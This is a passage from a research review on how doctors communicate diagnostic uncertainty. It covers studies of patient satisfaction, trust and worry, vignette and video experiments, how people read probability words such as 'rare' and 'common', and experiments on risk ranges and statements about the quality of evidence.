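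Doctors also cited trust as a reason both for and against mentioning uncertainty. One argued that a confident manner gives patients confidence, so there was no point in mentioning that a scan might have missed something. Another wanted to raise cancer even when it was unlikely, so that if it turned up later, the patient would know the doctor had thought about it. A third named cancer for a practical reason. Hospitals lose track of people, and a patient who knows the test is for cancer will ring to ask for the result.

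The doctors were predicting how patients react, and those who disagreed can't all be right about the same patient. They were also speaking to an interviewer, and some might have said more, or less, to a frightened patient.

### Whether patients are more satisfied

In Gordon's study, patients were more satisfied when their physicians expressed more uncertainty. But those physicians also gave more information, made more positive remarks and did more to involve the patient, all of which were also linked to satisfaction. Once the researchers took these behaviors into account, expressing uncertainty was no longer linked to satisfaction.

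A made-up example shows how such a link can arise even if voicing doubt has no effect on satisfaction. Suppose one doctor explains a lot and satisfies 80% of patients, while another explains little and satisfies 60%, whether or not they voice doubt. In 100 visits each, the first doctor voices doubt 90 times and the second 50 times. Of the 140 visits with doubt, 102 end with a satisfied patient (72 plus 30), or 73%. Of the 60 visits without it, 38 do (8 plus 30), or 63%. Anyone who looked only at doubt and satisfaction would wrongly attribute the ten-point difference to voicing doubt.

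This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, how much the doctor explains) produces a misleading link between two others. The usual remedy is to compare visits with similar amounts of explanation. But if a doctor explains more *because* they have just admitted doubt, the explanation is part of the admission's effect, and the adjustment hides a real benefit. Gordon's result is compatible with either possibility. Dahm and colleagues summarise it as showing that explicit doubt was associated with satisfaction only when doctors also used these other kinds of talk. That would be a different finding, because it implies that doubt helps when a doctor combines it with explanation.

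In Epstein's study, doctors who said "I don't know" did not get lower ratings. However, the ratings came from about 50 of each doctor's ordinary patients, who had not heard the conversations with the actors. The doctors also said "I don't know" so rarely that the study was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

Empathy was associated with higher ratings, but only when doctors had shown it to the actors with vague symptoms. It may not relieve a specific worry, however. *New research investigates how physicians can best reassure patients*, a report from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, describes video-recorded visits in which appeals to patients' emotions failed to reassure them. The researcher's explanation was that people go to a doctor for medical expertise.

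#### Women choosing breast surgery

The clearest sign that discussing uncertainty can leave patients less satisfied with their decisions comes from a Rhode Island breast clinic. *Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction* (Politi, Clark and colleagues, 2011) studied 75 women who had to make a decision when no option was clearly best. Of these, 46 had cancer and were deciding on treatment, and 29 were deciding how to prevent it. The researchers scored how far each surgeon involved the woman in the decision and how well the surgeon explained three kinds of uncertainty. The five surgeons discussed chance, which the 2011 taxonomy calls probability, in 93% of the appointments. They discussed what it calls ambiguity much less often, covering the uncertainty around a risk estimate in 48% and the quality of the evidence in 28%.

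The women rated their satisfaction with the decision one to two weeks later, before any surgery. Among the women with cancer, those whose surgeons communicated more uncertainty were less likely to be highly satisfied (a coefficient of −1.77, p < 0.002). The researchers found no such effect among the women making prevention decisions. For all 75 women together, the association was negative but too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.15). Secondary accounts disagree about the result, and at least one says, contrary to the paper, that uncertainty raised satisfaction.

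The confusion probably comes from a second paper, apparently about the same women. Politi, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of physicians' reactions to uncertainty on patients' decision satisfaction*, found that women were more satisfied when their surgeons reported more anxiety about uncertainty. The questionnaire measured how the surgeons felt, so the finding doesn't show what they told patients. There were also only five surgeons, and patients may have liked the anxious ones better for some other reason. Politi has since suggested that clinicians who can relate to patients' discomfort may be better at helping them cope, while repeating that acknowledging uncertainty can lower satisfaction at first.

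Two findings in the first paper weigh against surgeons keeping quiet about uncertainty. The loss of satisfaction was smaller among women with cancer whose surgeons involved them more in the decision. Discussing uncertainty also had no detectable link with how aggressive a treatment the women chose or whether they followed the recommendation.

Lower satisfaction may not be a bad result. A woman who has just learned that nobody knows which operation is better has good reason to feel less satisfied than one who believes there is a right answer and that she picked it. Politi and colleagues point to other measures of a good decision, such as whether the patient understands the options and whether the choice fits her preferences.

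### What the recordings miss

A recording captures only the doubt a doctor voices. If a doctor calls a pain "muscular", someone listening to the recording can't tell whether the doctor was sure or had an unspoken worry. Dahm and colleagues found no study that described how leaving out uncertainty affected patients' experience of care.

Most of what is known about doctors keeping quiet about their uncertainty comes from cases that went wrong. The 2021 review by Cox and colleagues describes an Australian collection of 142 diagnostic incidents reported by GPs. In five, the main factor was that the patient had not properly understood the need for further assessment or how diagnosis works. One patient with appendicitis had not fully understood that the first diagnosis, gastroenteritis, was provisional. In a British study of people whose cancer was found in an emergency department, GPs had often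 diagnosed something harmless without discussing the alternatives, and some patients may have kept believing that diagnosis. These studies establish that silence can delay a diagnosis, but not how often it does, because nobody collected the many visits in which a doctor kept quiet and the patient got better.

Patients whose doctors express uncertainty also differ from those whose doctors don't. Gordon's physicians expressed more uncertainty to patients who had more education, wanted more information and asked more questions. In Politi's study, satisfaction fell further among more educated women as surgeons communicated more uncertainty. So the same openness about uncertainty could look helpful in one clinic and harmful in another only because their patients differ. The illness matters too, since a puzzling one makes the doctor less sure and gives the patient more reason to be unhappy, regardless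 of what the doctor says.

Using actors as patients removes the differences between patients, but the doctors still choose their own words, and a doctor who readily admits doubt may also be kinder or more skilled. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to keep the case and the doctor the same and assign the wording at random.

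## How patients react in controlled vignette experiments

In a vignette experiment, participants read or watch a consultation, imagine being the patient or the patient's parent, and report how they would feel and what they would do. Researchers vary one feature of the consultation, such as whether the doctor admits to being unsure, and randomly assign participants to the different versions. This gives researchers control that recordings of real visits lack, but participants are responding to an imagined illness.

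Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. Parents in one thought less of a doctor who said "not sure", while most people in the other preferred the doctor who voiced more doubt.

### Three ways to tell a parent

Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 71 American parents an account of a child with three weeks of stomach pain and inconclusive test results. Each parent read one of three endings, in which the doctor either said outright that they were not sure which disease the child had, listed several diseases it could be, or named the "most likely" one.

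Parents who read a vignette in which the doctor was "not sure" rated the doctor as less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow instructions than parents whose vignette gave a list of possible diagnoses or a "most likely" diagnosis. Responses to those two versions were similar.

According to The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure*, all three groups then read that the doctor comforted the parent and set out a plan of further visits and tests over the next two weeks. So not knowing what would happen next doesn't explain why the first group, which read "not sure", reacted worse. Unlike the other two groups, it wasn't given the name of any disease.

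Parents may have disliked the admission of uncertainty, or they may have disliked not being given any possible diagnoses. A fourth group, in which the doctor said "I'm not sure, but it could be A or B", would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment also had no group in which the doctor sounded certain, so it can't show whether parents would have reacted better if the doctor had hidden the doubt.

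With only about 24 parents in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two wordings only if the difference was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations. The harm from "not sure" may well be real, but small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The apparent tie between the other two wordings is even weaker evidence, because the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

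Good ratings are also hard to interpret, because a parent who took "most likely" as a firm diagnosis would naturally think the doctor more competent. To check this, researchers would have to ask parents how likely they thought the doctor was to be wrong. Until someone does, higher trust is a poor reason to prefer the gentler wording.

### Two versions of the same visit

Cox and colleagues asked 111 members of the British public to rate filmed consultations. Each person watched two versions of one visit, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit, with the case and the order of the versions chosen at random. The doctor expressed doubt several times in one version, both explicitly and implicitly, and acknowledged none in the other. The researchers kept the rest of the consultation the same and based the scripts on what real doctors had said in their earlier study. Participants watched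 alone on their own devices and couldn't pause or replay the videos.

Afterwards, 71 of the 111 people (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 73%) preferred the version with more uncertainty. This preference was a little more common for the headache case (39 of 57) than for the bowel case (32 of 54). It was also more common among people who saw the more uncertain version first (71%) than among those who saw it second (56%), although that gap could be due to chance.

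Participants also rated each video right after watching it. Cox and colleagues used a strict significance threshold for these ratings because testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely.

| Rating (0 to 10) | Average change with more uncertainty | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Doctor's competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Desire for further tests | +0.31 | −0.70 to 1.31 |
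| Likelihood of seeking help if symptoms persist or worsen | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |
| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
| Trust | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |

Only the rise in worry was statistically significant. For the other ratings, there may have been no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. The confidence intervals help distinguish these possibilities. The data are hard to reconcile with a fall in trust of more than 0.3 points out of 10, which is fairly good evidence that expressing uncertainty did little harm to trust on average. The interval for further tests is much wider, so the experiment leaves open whether doctors are right to fear that candour leads to needless scans.

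The result for seeking further help is not very informative. Most people said they would very probably go back whichever video they had watched, so the ratings were already near the top of the scale and could hardly rise.

Participants also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Some found the uncertain doctor more honest, while one took the offer of a lumbar puncture on a second visit as a sign that the doctor lacked confidence. Some felt reassured that the doctor had considered cancer, and others said that mentioning it would make them overthink. A few were more worried by the fuller version but still preferred it, including one who wrote, "I would always rather know the full truth".

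People who preferred the uncertain version most often said it was more informative. That makes the 64% harder to interpret, because the doctor in that version also said more about the tests and the alternative diagnoses. People may have liked the added explanation despite the uncertainty.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments made different comparisons. One compared American parents who read only an admission of ignorance, and reacted badly, with parents who read the names of possible diseases. Cox and colleagues compared a doctor who expressed uncertainty and explained it with one who expressed none. Both results fit the idea that people accept, or even welcome, uncertainty when it comes with information and dislike it when it doesn't.

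In a British survey with similar results, Jane Ogden and colleagues asked 66 GPs and 550 of their patients how various signs of uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence in the doctor. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* reports that respondents expected direct statements such as "I don't know" to reduce confidence, and that patients rated them as more damaging than the GPs did. Respondents thought looking something up in a book or on a computer would be harmless or even helpful.

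"Let's see what happens" also did badly in Ogden's survey. Cousin (2012), in *The Impact of Physician Communication Style as a Function of Patient Characteristics*, contrasts it with the less damaging "I need time to find out". With either phrase the doctor is asking the patient to wait, but only the second implies that the doctor will do something in the meantime. Neither amounts to safety-netting. However, respondents judged the phrases out of context, and a patient who hears "I don't know" in a surgery usually hears much more as well.

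The studies also differed in that each American parent read one ending, while the British participants saw both videos before choosing. By then they knew what the less forthcoming doctor had left out, which a real patient never finds out. The 64% is therefore best read as a considered opinion about how doctors should talk, while the parents' ratings are closer to a first reaction. This difference can't fully explain the contrasting results, because the British participants rated trust after each video separately and it didn't fall.

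#### Who took part, and what they risked

About two-thirds of the participants in the video experiment were women, about two-thirds were over 50, and three-quarters had a degree. Preferences did not differ detectably by education, but only 26 participants had no degree, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. In Ogden's survey, older patients and those who knew their doctor better were more tolerant of uncertainty, so a younger sample might have liked the franker video less.

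Much larger experiments are possible. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* calculated that a trial of uncertainty statements in an online treatment tool would need 1,749 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a small effect on perceived trustworthiness, nearly 25 times as many as the experiment with parents had.

The other weakness, which larger samples would not fix, is that these experiments measure intentions. It is easy to say "I would go back", but going back may mean losing a day's pay, finding childcare and risking the embarrassment of a false alarm. One participant in the video experiment said they would have "wavered" about returning after the more confident version. That kind of hesitation might matter a lot in real life, but it barely registers on a scale where most answers are near the top.

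### The doctor's manner and gender

Patients pick up on more than a clinician's words. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands one of several versions of a filmed consultation. The versions differed in the oncologist's gender, how much uncertainty the oncologist expressed, and whether the oncologist expressed it verbally or non-verbally.

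Non-verbal uncertainty lowered trust (coefficient −0.72, standard error 0.15) and made people more inclined to seek a second opinion (0.67, standard error 0.16). Both effects arose partly because viewers felt more uncertain themselves. Verbal uncertainty had no detectable effect on either outcome, and neither did the oncologist's gender. Each person saw only one version, so the result suggests that verbal uncertainty can be harmless even when viewers have nothing to compare it with. However, people who have been through cancer treatment may be more used to hearing doctors express uncertainty than most.

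This is mildly encouraging for an AI assistant that answers in text, because it has no facial expression or faltering voice to give the wrong impression. But it also can't soften "I don't know" with a calm manner.

Two studies by Gaëtan Cousin and colleagues did find that the doctor's gender mattered. In the first, 120 adults imagined having had acute back pain for a couple of weeks and read a doctor's explanation of it. The confident doctor said that hot or cold compresses don't work, while the uncertain one couldn't say whether they do. Cousin reports the average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5:

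| Doctor | Little uncertainty | Much uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3.51 | 2.32 | −1.19 |
| Man | 2.72 | 2.49 | −0.23 |

The researchers had expected patients to judge women doctors more harshly, and sounding unsure did lower the woman's score far more than the man's. But the two uncertain doctors received similar scores. The confident woman scored 3.51, much higher than the confident man, and prejudice against women doctors doesn't readily explain that. The difference in how uncertainty affected the two was also only just significant (p = 0.049).

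The second study used videos of 36 Swiss GPs with 69 real patients. Patients were less satisfied when the doctor expressed more uncertainty, but only when the doctor was a woman and the patient a man. Unlike the first study, this one didn't randomly assign the uncertainty, so the patients' problems may explain part of the link. Sixteen of the GPs were women, each with at most one male patient, so the finding rests on 16 pairs or fewer. The pattern also didn't differ significantly from the one for male doctors with female patients, so it's possible that the same link exists whenever doctor and patient are of different sexes.

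Other evidence points the opposite way. Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) showed recordings of medical students with actor patients to 244 people, who were less satisfied when students expressed more uncertainty. Cousin notes that this link tended to be stronger for male students, although the difference was only marginally significant. One study found a penalty for women, another suggests a penalty for men, and a third found no effect of gender, so it is safest to conclude that a gender effect has not yet been established.

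In *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction* (2013), the published version of the two studies, Cousin and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know about medical uncertainties. They do not advise women doctors to keep quiet about uncertainty, but they argue that how women should convey it is still unsettled.

#### When the sources disagree

A patient may also become unsure because two sources contradict each other, such as a GP and a specialist, or a GP and a chatbot. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* and most of the experiments focus on what a single doctor says. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a more recent set of experiments, instead gave people either conflicting or ambiguous information about whether a medicine works.

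People found sources less credible when their information conflicted than when it was ambiguous. Average credibility was 51 with conflicting information and 62 with ambiguous information when the sources were doctors, and 38 and 49 when they had no stated occupation. Being a doctor raised credibility by about 13 points in both situations but hardly changed the 11-point gap between them. A single doctor who explains that the evidence is imprecise may therefore keep more credibility than two who confidently disagree.

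### When worry counts as harm

The clearest finding of the British video experiment was that people worry more when doctors voice doubt. Many doctors give this as their reason for not voicing it. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) argues that this reasoning is too hasty, because worry is unpleasant but not always harmful.

Cox and Fritz use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm, under which an event harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A man who worries about his headache, goes back when it worsens and gets treatment in time is better off for having worried. They call this "appropriate worry". Worry is harmful when it is out of proportion to the risk, seriously interferes with someone's life, or concerns something the person can do nothing about.

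So a doctor can partly control what kind of worry a patient goes home with. "We can't completely rule out a bleed" frightens the patient without giving them anything to do. If the doctor adds that a bleed is very unlikely, and that the patient should come straight back if they get a second sudden headache, the patient's fear is more proportionate and they know when to act on it.

A critic could reply that most people who worry will never benefit, because they don't have the disease. In the earlier headache example, about 1 in 900 people with a normal early scan still had a bleed. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning this remaining risk raises the chance that someone with a missed bleed returns in time from 80% to 90%. Of 9,000 people told, ten have a bleed. Eight of them would have come back in time anyway, one comes back because of the warning, and one doesn't come back in time. The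 other 8,990 worry without having a bleed.

Whether warning patients about diagnostic uncertainty is worth the worry it causes depends partly on how bad the worry is, which was about one point out of ten in the video experiment. It also depends on whether the warning makes patients more likely to return when they should, and Cox and Fritz acknowledge a lack of research on this. If it doesn't, "appropriate worry" is much harder to justify in this case.

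The second part of their argument, which doesn't depend on behaviour, is that even harmful worry can be worth causing if the information brings other benefits, above all by letting people understand their situation and make their own decisions. The video experiment supports this part better, since many participants wanted the information simply to understand. Cox and colleagues also cite patients with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, who saw being told about the uncertainty as "the lesser of two evils".

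### What silence costs

Keeping quiet doesn't reliably prevent worry. Some patients will look up their symptoms when they get home. A researcher observing British acute care found that when doctors didn't explain why they were ordering tests, patients sometimes guessed, and their guesses could be frightening. In one study of late cancer diagnoses, included in a 2021 review by Cox and colleagues, many patients said nobody had told them why they were having invasive and sometimes painful investigations.

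Silence about uncertainty harms people whose symptoms have gone unexplained for years in a different way. They often have to convince others that they are ill, and a doctor who won't acknowledge the limits of medical knowledge can seem to be dismissing them. Cox and Fritz add that if doctors routinely withhold doubts, even out of kindness, people may come to trust the profession less. That is plausible, but vignette experiments can't test it because it is a prediction about the long run.

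All of this requires doctors to weigh consequences they can't foresee. The philosopher James Lenman has raised this problem, known as cluelessness, as a general objection to judging actions by their results. The usual reply is that people should act on the results they can reasonably expect. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a 99% chance of a cure and a 1% chance of a severe reaction has chosen well, even if this patient has the reaction.

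The reply works only if doctors' expectations are reasonably accurate, and there is reason to doubt that. The GPs in Ogden's study underestimated how much a spoken admission of uncertainty would reduce patients' confidence. Cox and Fritz cite evidence that clinicians often underestimate how much information patients want and overestimate their desire to make the decisions. A doctor could therefore say "I don't know" too casually or withhold a useful explanation.

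#### Whom to tell

About 64% of people prefer to hear more and about 36% don't, so it would help to know in advance who is in the second group. Cox and colleagues looked for predictors of this preference and found none. Neither sex nor education was significantly associated with it, and a 12-item questionnaire on how poorly people tolerate uncertainty didn't predict it either.

Guessing from appearances is harmful if the guesses are biased. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which Black patients received less information from their doctors than white patients did. They conclude that doctors should err on the side of telling every patient more, because withholding information from some patients can deepen existing inequalities.

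*A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* found 11 publications that advised clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly, while three advised them to adjust how much they say to what the patient wants and can tolerate. One suggested adjustment is to use more implicit wording, such as "it could be". But if the patient doesn't recognise this wording as doubt, using it is hard to distinguish from not mentioning the uncertainty.

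Some participants in the video experiment said the level of detail should be up to the patient, but patients can't ask about something they have never heard of. A patient who assumes that a normal scan rules out a bleed has no reason to ask what the scan might have missed. The doctor could first say that the scan is very good but not perfect, and then ask how much more the patient would like to hear.

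## Experiments on words, numbers and ranges

A patient who hears that a scan is "very good but not perfect" might think it misses one bleed in a thousand, or one in ten. The doctor could instead give a number or a range, and say how strong the evidence for it is. Researchers have compared these options in experiments, some about health risks and some about unrelated facts, such as the number of tigers in India.

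### What people understand by "rare" and "common"

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, most of which asked lay people to put a percentage on a probability word. The last column of the table gives the meanings that European guidelines assign to some of the same words for describing a drug's side effects.

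| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest individual answers | European meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% | |
| Likely | 72% | | |
| Very common | 60% | 5–100% | 10% or more |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% | 1% to under 10% |
| Possible | 43% | | |
| Uncommon | 18% | 0–90% | 0.1% to under 1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% | |
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% | 0.01% to under 0.1% |

The lowest and highest answers come from only four studies, and one careless participant can produce a 0% or a 100%. But the averages also vary a lot. "Common" averaged 34% in one study and 71% in another. Putting "very" in front of it raised the pooled average by about one percentage point. People put a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%, a smaller difference than one might expect.

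How people interpret a probability word may also depend on the subject and the speaker. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study in Scotland, people who use avalanche warnings read "likely" as 59% on average, compared with 72% in health studies. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than blunt ones, so a patient who hears "possible" from a polite doctor can't rule out that the doctor means "likely".

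### The European bands for side effects

In 1998 the European Commission tried to solve this problem by giving five words fixed meanings in drug leaflets. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people who take the drug, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Hardly anyone uses the words this way in ordinary speech, and other official schemes define them differently. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested American intelligence agencies' guidelines, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. A side effect with a 15% chance is therefore "very common" in a European leaflet, while an intelligence analyst would call an event with the same chance "very unlikely".

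Patients who don't know how the European words are defined greatly overestimate the risks. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet giving the frequency of side effects either in those words or in numbers. People who read "common" put the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. For "rare" the gap was about 10 points, a much larger error in proportion because the true risk is below 0.1%.

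*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review from 2026, reports on 120 people taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Those who read the word "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. A patient who turns down a drug because they think the risk is 34% may be reasoning well from a wrong estimate.

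These percentages may partly reflect how the question was asked, since few people ever need to put a number on "rare" and 10% may simply be the smallest percentage that comes to mind. But Büchter and colleagues found that words also did worse than numbers on questions that didn't ask for a percentage. On six-point scales, people who read numbers were more satisfied with the leaflet (by 0.48 points) and more willing to take the drug (by 0.90 points for "common" side effects and 0.39 for "rare" ones). So the misreading seems to affect what people intend to do. Whether it affects what they do is less clear, because nearly all the trials used imaginary illnesses and none followed people up. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials.

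Giving people numbers does not eliminate overestimation. Depending on the trial, only 9% to 50% of people who had just read the number gave the correct risk. Numbers can also mislead badly when the baseline risk is left out. In 1995, British women heard that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%, which meant about one extra case in 7,000 women. Many stopped taking the pills, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

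Most patients nevertheless want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. But doctors mostly give them words. In one survey, family physicians used numbers or graphics to describe heart risk in only 27% of visits. In the one trial in Büchter's review that combined the two, the word appeared to weaken the effect of the number. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it is only a reason to test the combination properly.

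### A 10% risk and a 5–20% risk

Suppose an operation has a 10% risk of a serious complication. If that figure is exact, the only uncertainty is what the 2011 taxonomy calls probability. If the surgeon can only say that the risk is between 5% and 20%, there is also ambiguity, because anywhere from 50 to 200 in 1,000 patients could have the complication.

For a patient who has to decide today, the extra layer may make no difference to the odds. Suppose the evidence leaves a two-thirds chance that the true risk is 5% and a one-third chance that it is 20%. The patient's overall chance of the complication is then

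⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%,

which is the same as before. Someone who cared only about that chance would be indifferent between the two operations. But people generally prefer a known risk to an unknown one, even when the overall odds are equal. Researchers call this ambiguity aversion. In health studies they also use the term when people worry more, or think their risk is higher, after learning that an estimate is imprecise.

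Ambiguity matters for the decision if something can reduce it. A patient who would accept the operation at a 5% risk and refuse it at 20% has good reason to want a test that shows which figure applies. A patient told only "Your risk is 10%" can't tell from this that such a test might be worth having.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, a 2025 paper, argues against showing patients the range around a risk estimate by default. If a model puts someone's risk of dying within five years at 30%, the doctor can say that about 30 of 100 similar people would die and 70 would live. The patient already doesn't know which group they will be in, and adding a range makes the conversation even harder. This argument is fair when both ends of the range lead to the same choice, but when they lead to different choices, the patient needs to know the range.

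### Ranges and worry

Paul Han, who co-wrote the 2011 taxonomy, worked with Klein and other colleagues on *Laypersons' Responses to the Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Cancer Risk Estimates* (2009), which reports focus groups with 48 Americans aged 50 to 74. Participants imagined having a risk of colorectal cancer, given either as a single figure such as 9% or as a range such as 5% to 13%. Most said the range worried them more and made the risk seem higher. Others felt the opposite or saw no difference, and their explanations suggested that optimism and a wish to feel less vulnerable played a part.

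Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, found that giving the risk as a range increased worry about cancer in an experiment with 240 adults aged 40 and over. The effect was stronger among less optimistic people and when the range appeared as text. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a range in text raised both worry and perceived risk, while a range on a bar graph lowered both. But text and graphics had similar effects in a second experiment, with 135 people and fuller versions of both formats, so these results don't establish that graphs keep people calm.

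People who saw a range in the first experiment did not see a central estimate. A reader told only "5% to 13%" has to settle on a number, and a pessimist may well settle on 13%. That would explain why optimism mattered, and it suggests that "about 9%, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 13%" might cause less alarm.

A later Dutch replication with 239 people found no overall increase in worry. A range made the risk seem higher only when people believed that a calculator had worked out the estimate from personal details. An assistant that tailors its figures to the user might therefore make a risk seem higher by giving a range.

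Low optimism is the best-supported sign that someone will react badly to a range, though the evidence comes from a single modest experiment. Asking people how well they tolerate ambiguity seems less useful. *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs* used American national survey data to test whether tolerance changed the link between seeing medicine as full of conflicting advice and 15 other health measures, such as worry about cancer. None of the 15 results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The paper also questions researchers' common practice of inferring ambiguity aversion when people who see more ambiguity are more pessimistic, without measuring whether those people dislike it.

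*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a study in which people worried slightly more about a risk range that started at zero than about one that started at one in ten million. The zero made them suspect that the government was wrong and the true risk was higher. The guidance also reports that people treat a revised forecast as the start of a trend. A patient whose estimated risk rises from 10% to 15% after a test may expect it to keep rising, even though the new figure already takes the test into account.

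### Ranges and trust

Doctors, scientists and officials often fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. The most thorough test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which used non-medical facts in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

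In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. A second group also saw a minimum and a maximum (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read instead that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

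*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in spring 2020. People in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some were also given a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows the change in trust in the number, in standard deviations, compared with giving an estimate alone.

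| Experiments | Subject | People | Range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four pooled | Unemployment, tigers, temperature, migration | 4,249 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | Unemployment | 1,531 | No significant change | Not tested |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | COVID-19 hospital care | 10,519 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | COVID-19 deaths | 2,309 | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.25 |

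If trust follows a bell curve, a change of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than a typical reader of the verbal statement did. For a change of −0.15, the share is 56%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect. Ranges had no significant effect on trust in the source in either set of experiments, while verbal statements reduced it slightly in some experiments and not in others.

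The numerical statements in these experiments were also more precise than the verbal ones, so either difference could explain the result. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate. A reader told only that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" might have imagined 20%, and would have been right to trust it less. Testing a precise verbal statement, such as "it could be off by about one part in twenty", would have separated the two explanations. The result fits the earlier vignette experiments, in which saying only "not sure" did worse than expressing doubt and giving information with it.

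Hints of uncertainty don't reduce trust, apparently because people don't notice them. When van der Bles and colleagues added only "estimated" or "around" to a number, readers thought it no more or less certain than the number alone. Patients may overlook a doctor's "probably" in the same way.

Readers noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain they thought the figure was. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was large or small without more context. A patient might have the same difficulty with "5% to 20%" unless the doctor says whether the top of the range would change the advice.

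Readers' prior opinions did not seem to matter much. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less in general, but they reacted to uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In Kerr and colleagues' British experiment, people given the past week's average daily deaths trusted the figure about as much as people given a forecast for the coming week. This is mildly reassuring for doctors, who have to talk about both diagnosis and prognosis, although the forecast also had a wider range, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

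None of these readers was making a decision about their own health. Even the COVID-19 figures described whole populations, so the effect on trust in a personal diagnosis is still unknown. Han's experiments came closer to such a decision, but their main results concern worry and perceived risk. The two sets of findings are compatible because a range can worry patients without making them trust the doctor less, much as spoken doubt did in the British video experiment.

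### Saying how good the evidence is

A range shows how imprecise an estimate is, but it doesn't show whether the study behind it was badly run or included the wrong people. Medical researchers often grade evidence with a system called GRADE, which has standard phrases for how certain a finding is. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the public understands such statements, using a real trial of whether wearing glasses helps prevent COVID-19.

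The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. Each person read a summary, with or without a margin of error, that described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE phrases, in plain language or not at all. The researchers considered feeling "more unsure than sure" about the benefit to be the correct answer.

Without any statement about certainty, 21% of Americans and 42% of Norwegians chose that answer. With plain language, the figures rose to 37% and 53%. GRADE phrases may have helped Americans (33%) but made no difference in Norway (42%). Plain language also raised the share of Americans who agreed that not enough was known, from 67% to 89%. In Norway, 81% agreed without it, which left little room for improvement.

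Adding a margin of error to the plain statement cancelled much of the benefit. Correct answers fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, because more people concluded that the evidence was "very unsure". Of the 504 people who saw a margin of error, 73% misinterpreted it. Ranges hardly reduced trust in the trust experiments, but a reader can trust a range and still misunderstand it.

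*The effects of quality of evidence communication* describes two randomised trials of COVID-19 information, the second with 1,191 people. Some readers learned that the evidence was of high or low quality, and others were told nothing about its quality. In Holst and colleagues' summary of the results, readers told nothing tended to assume that the evidence was good, whereas those told it was poor trusted the information less, thought the measure less effective and were less likely to adopt it.

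That loss of trust, like the lower satisfaction among the women choosing breast surgery, may only mean that people understood what they heard. If communicators judged the label only by its effect on trust, they would drop it and leave people believing that the evidence was strong.

### People who struggle with numbers

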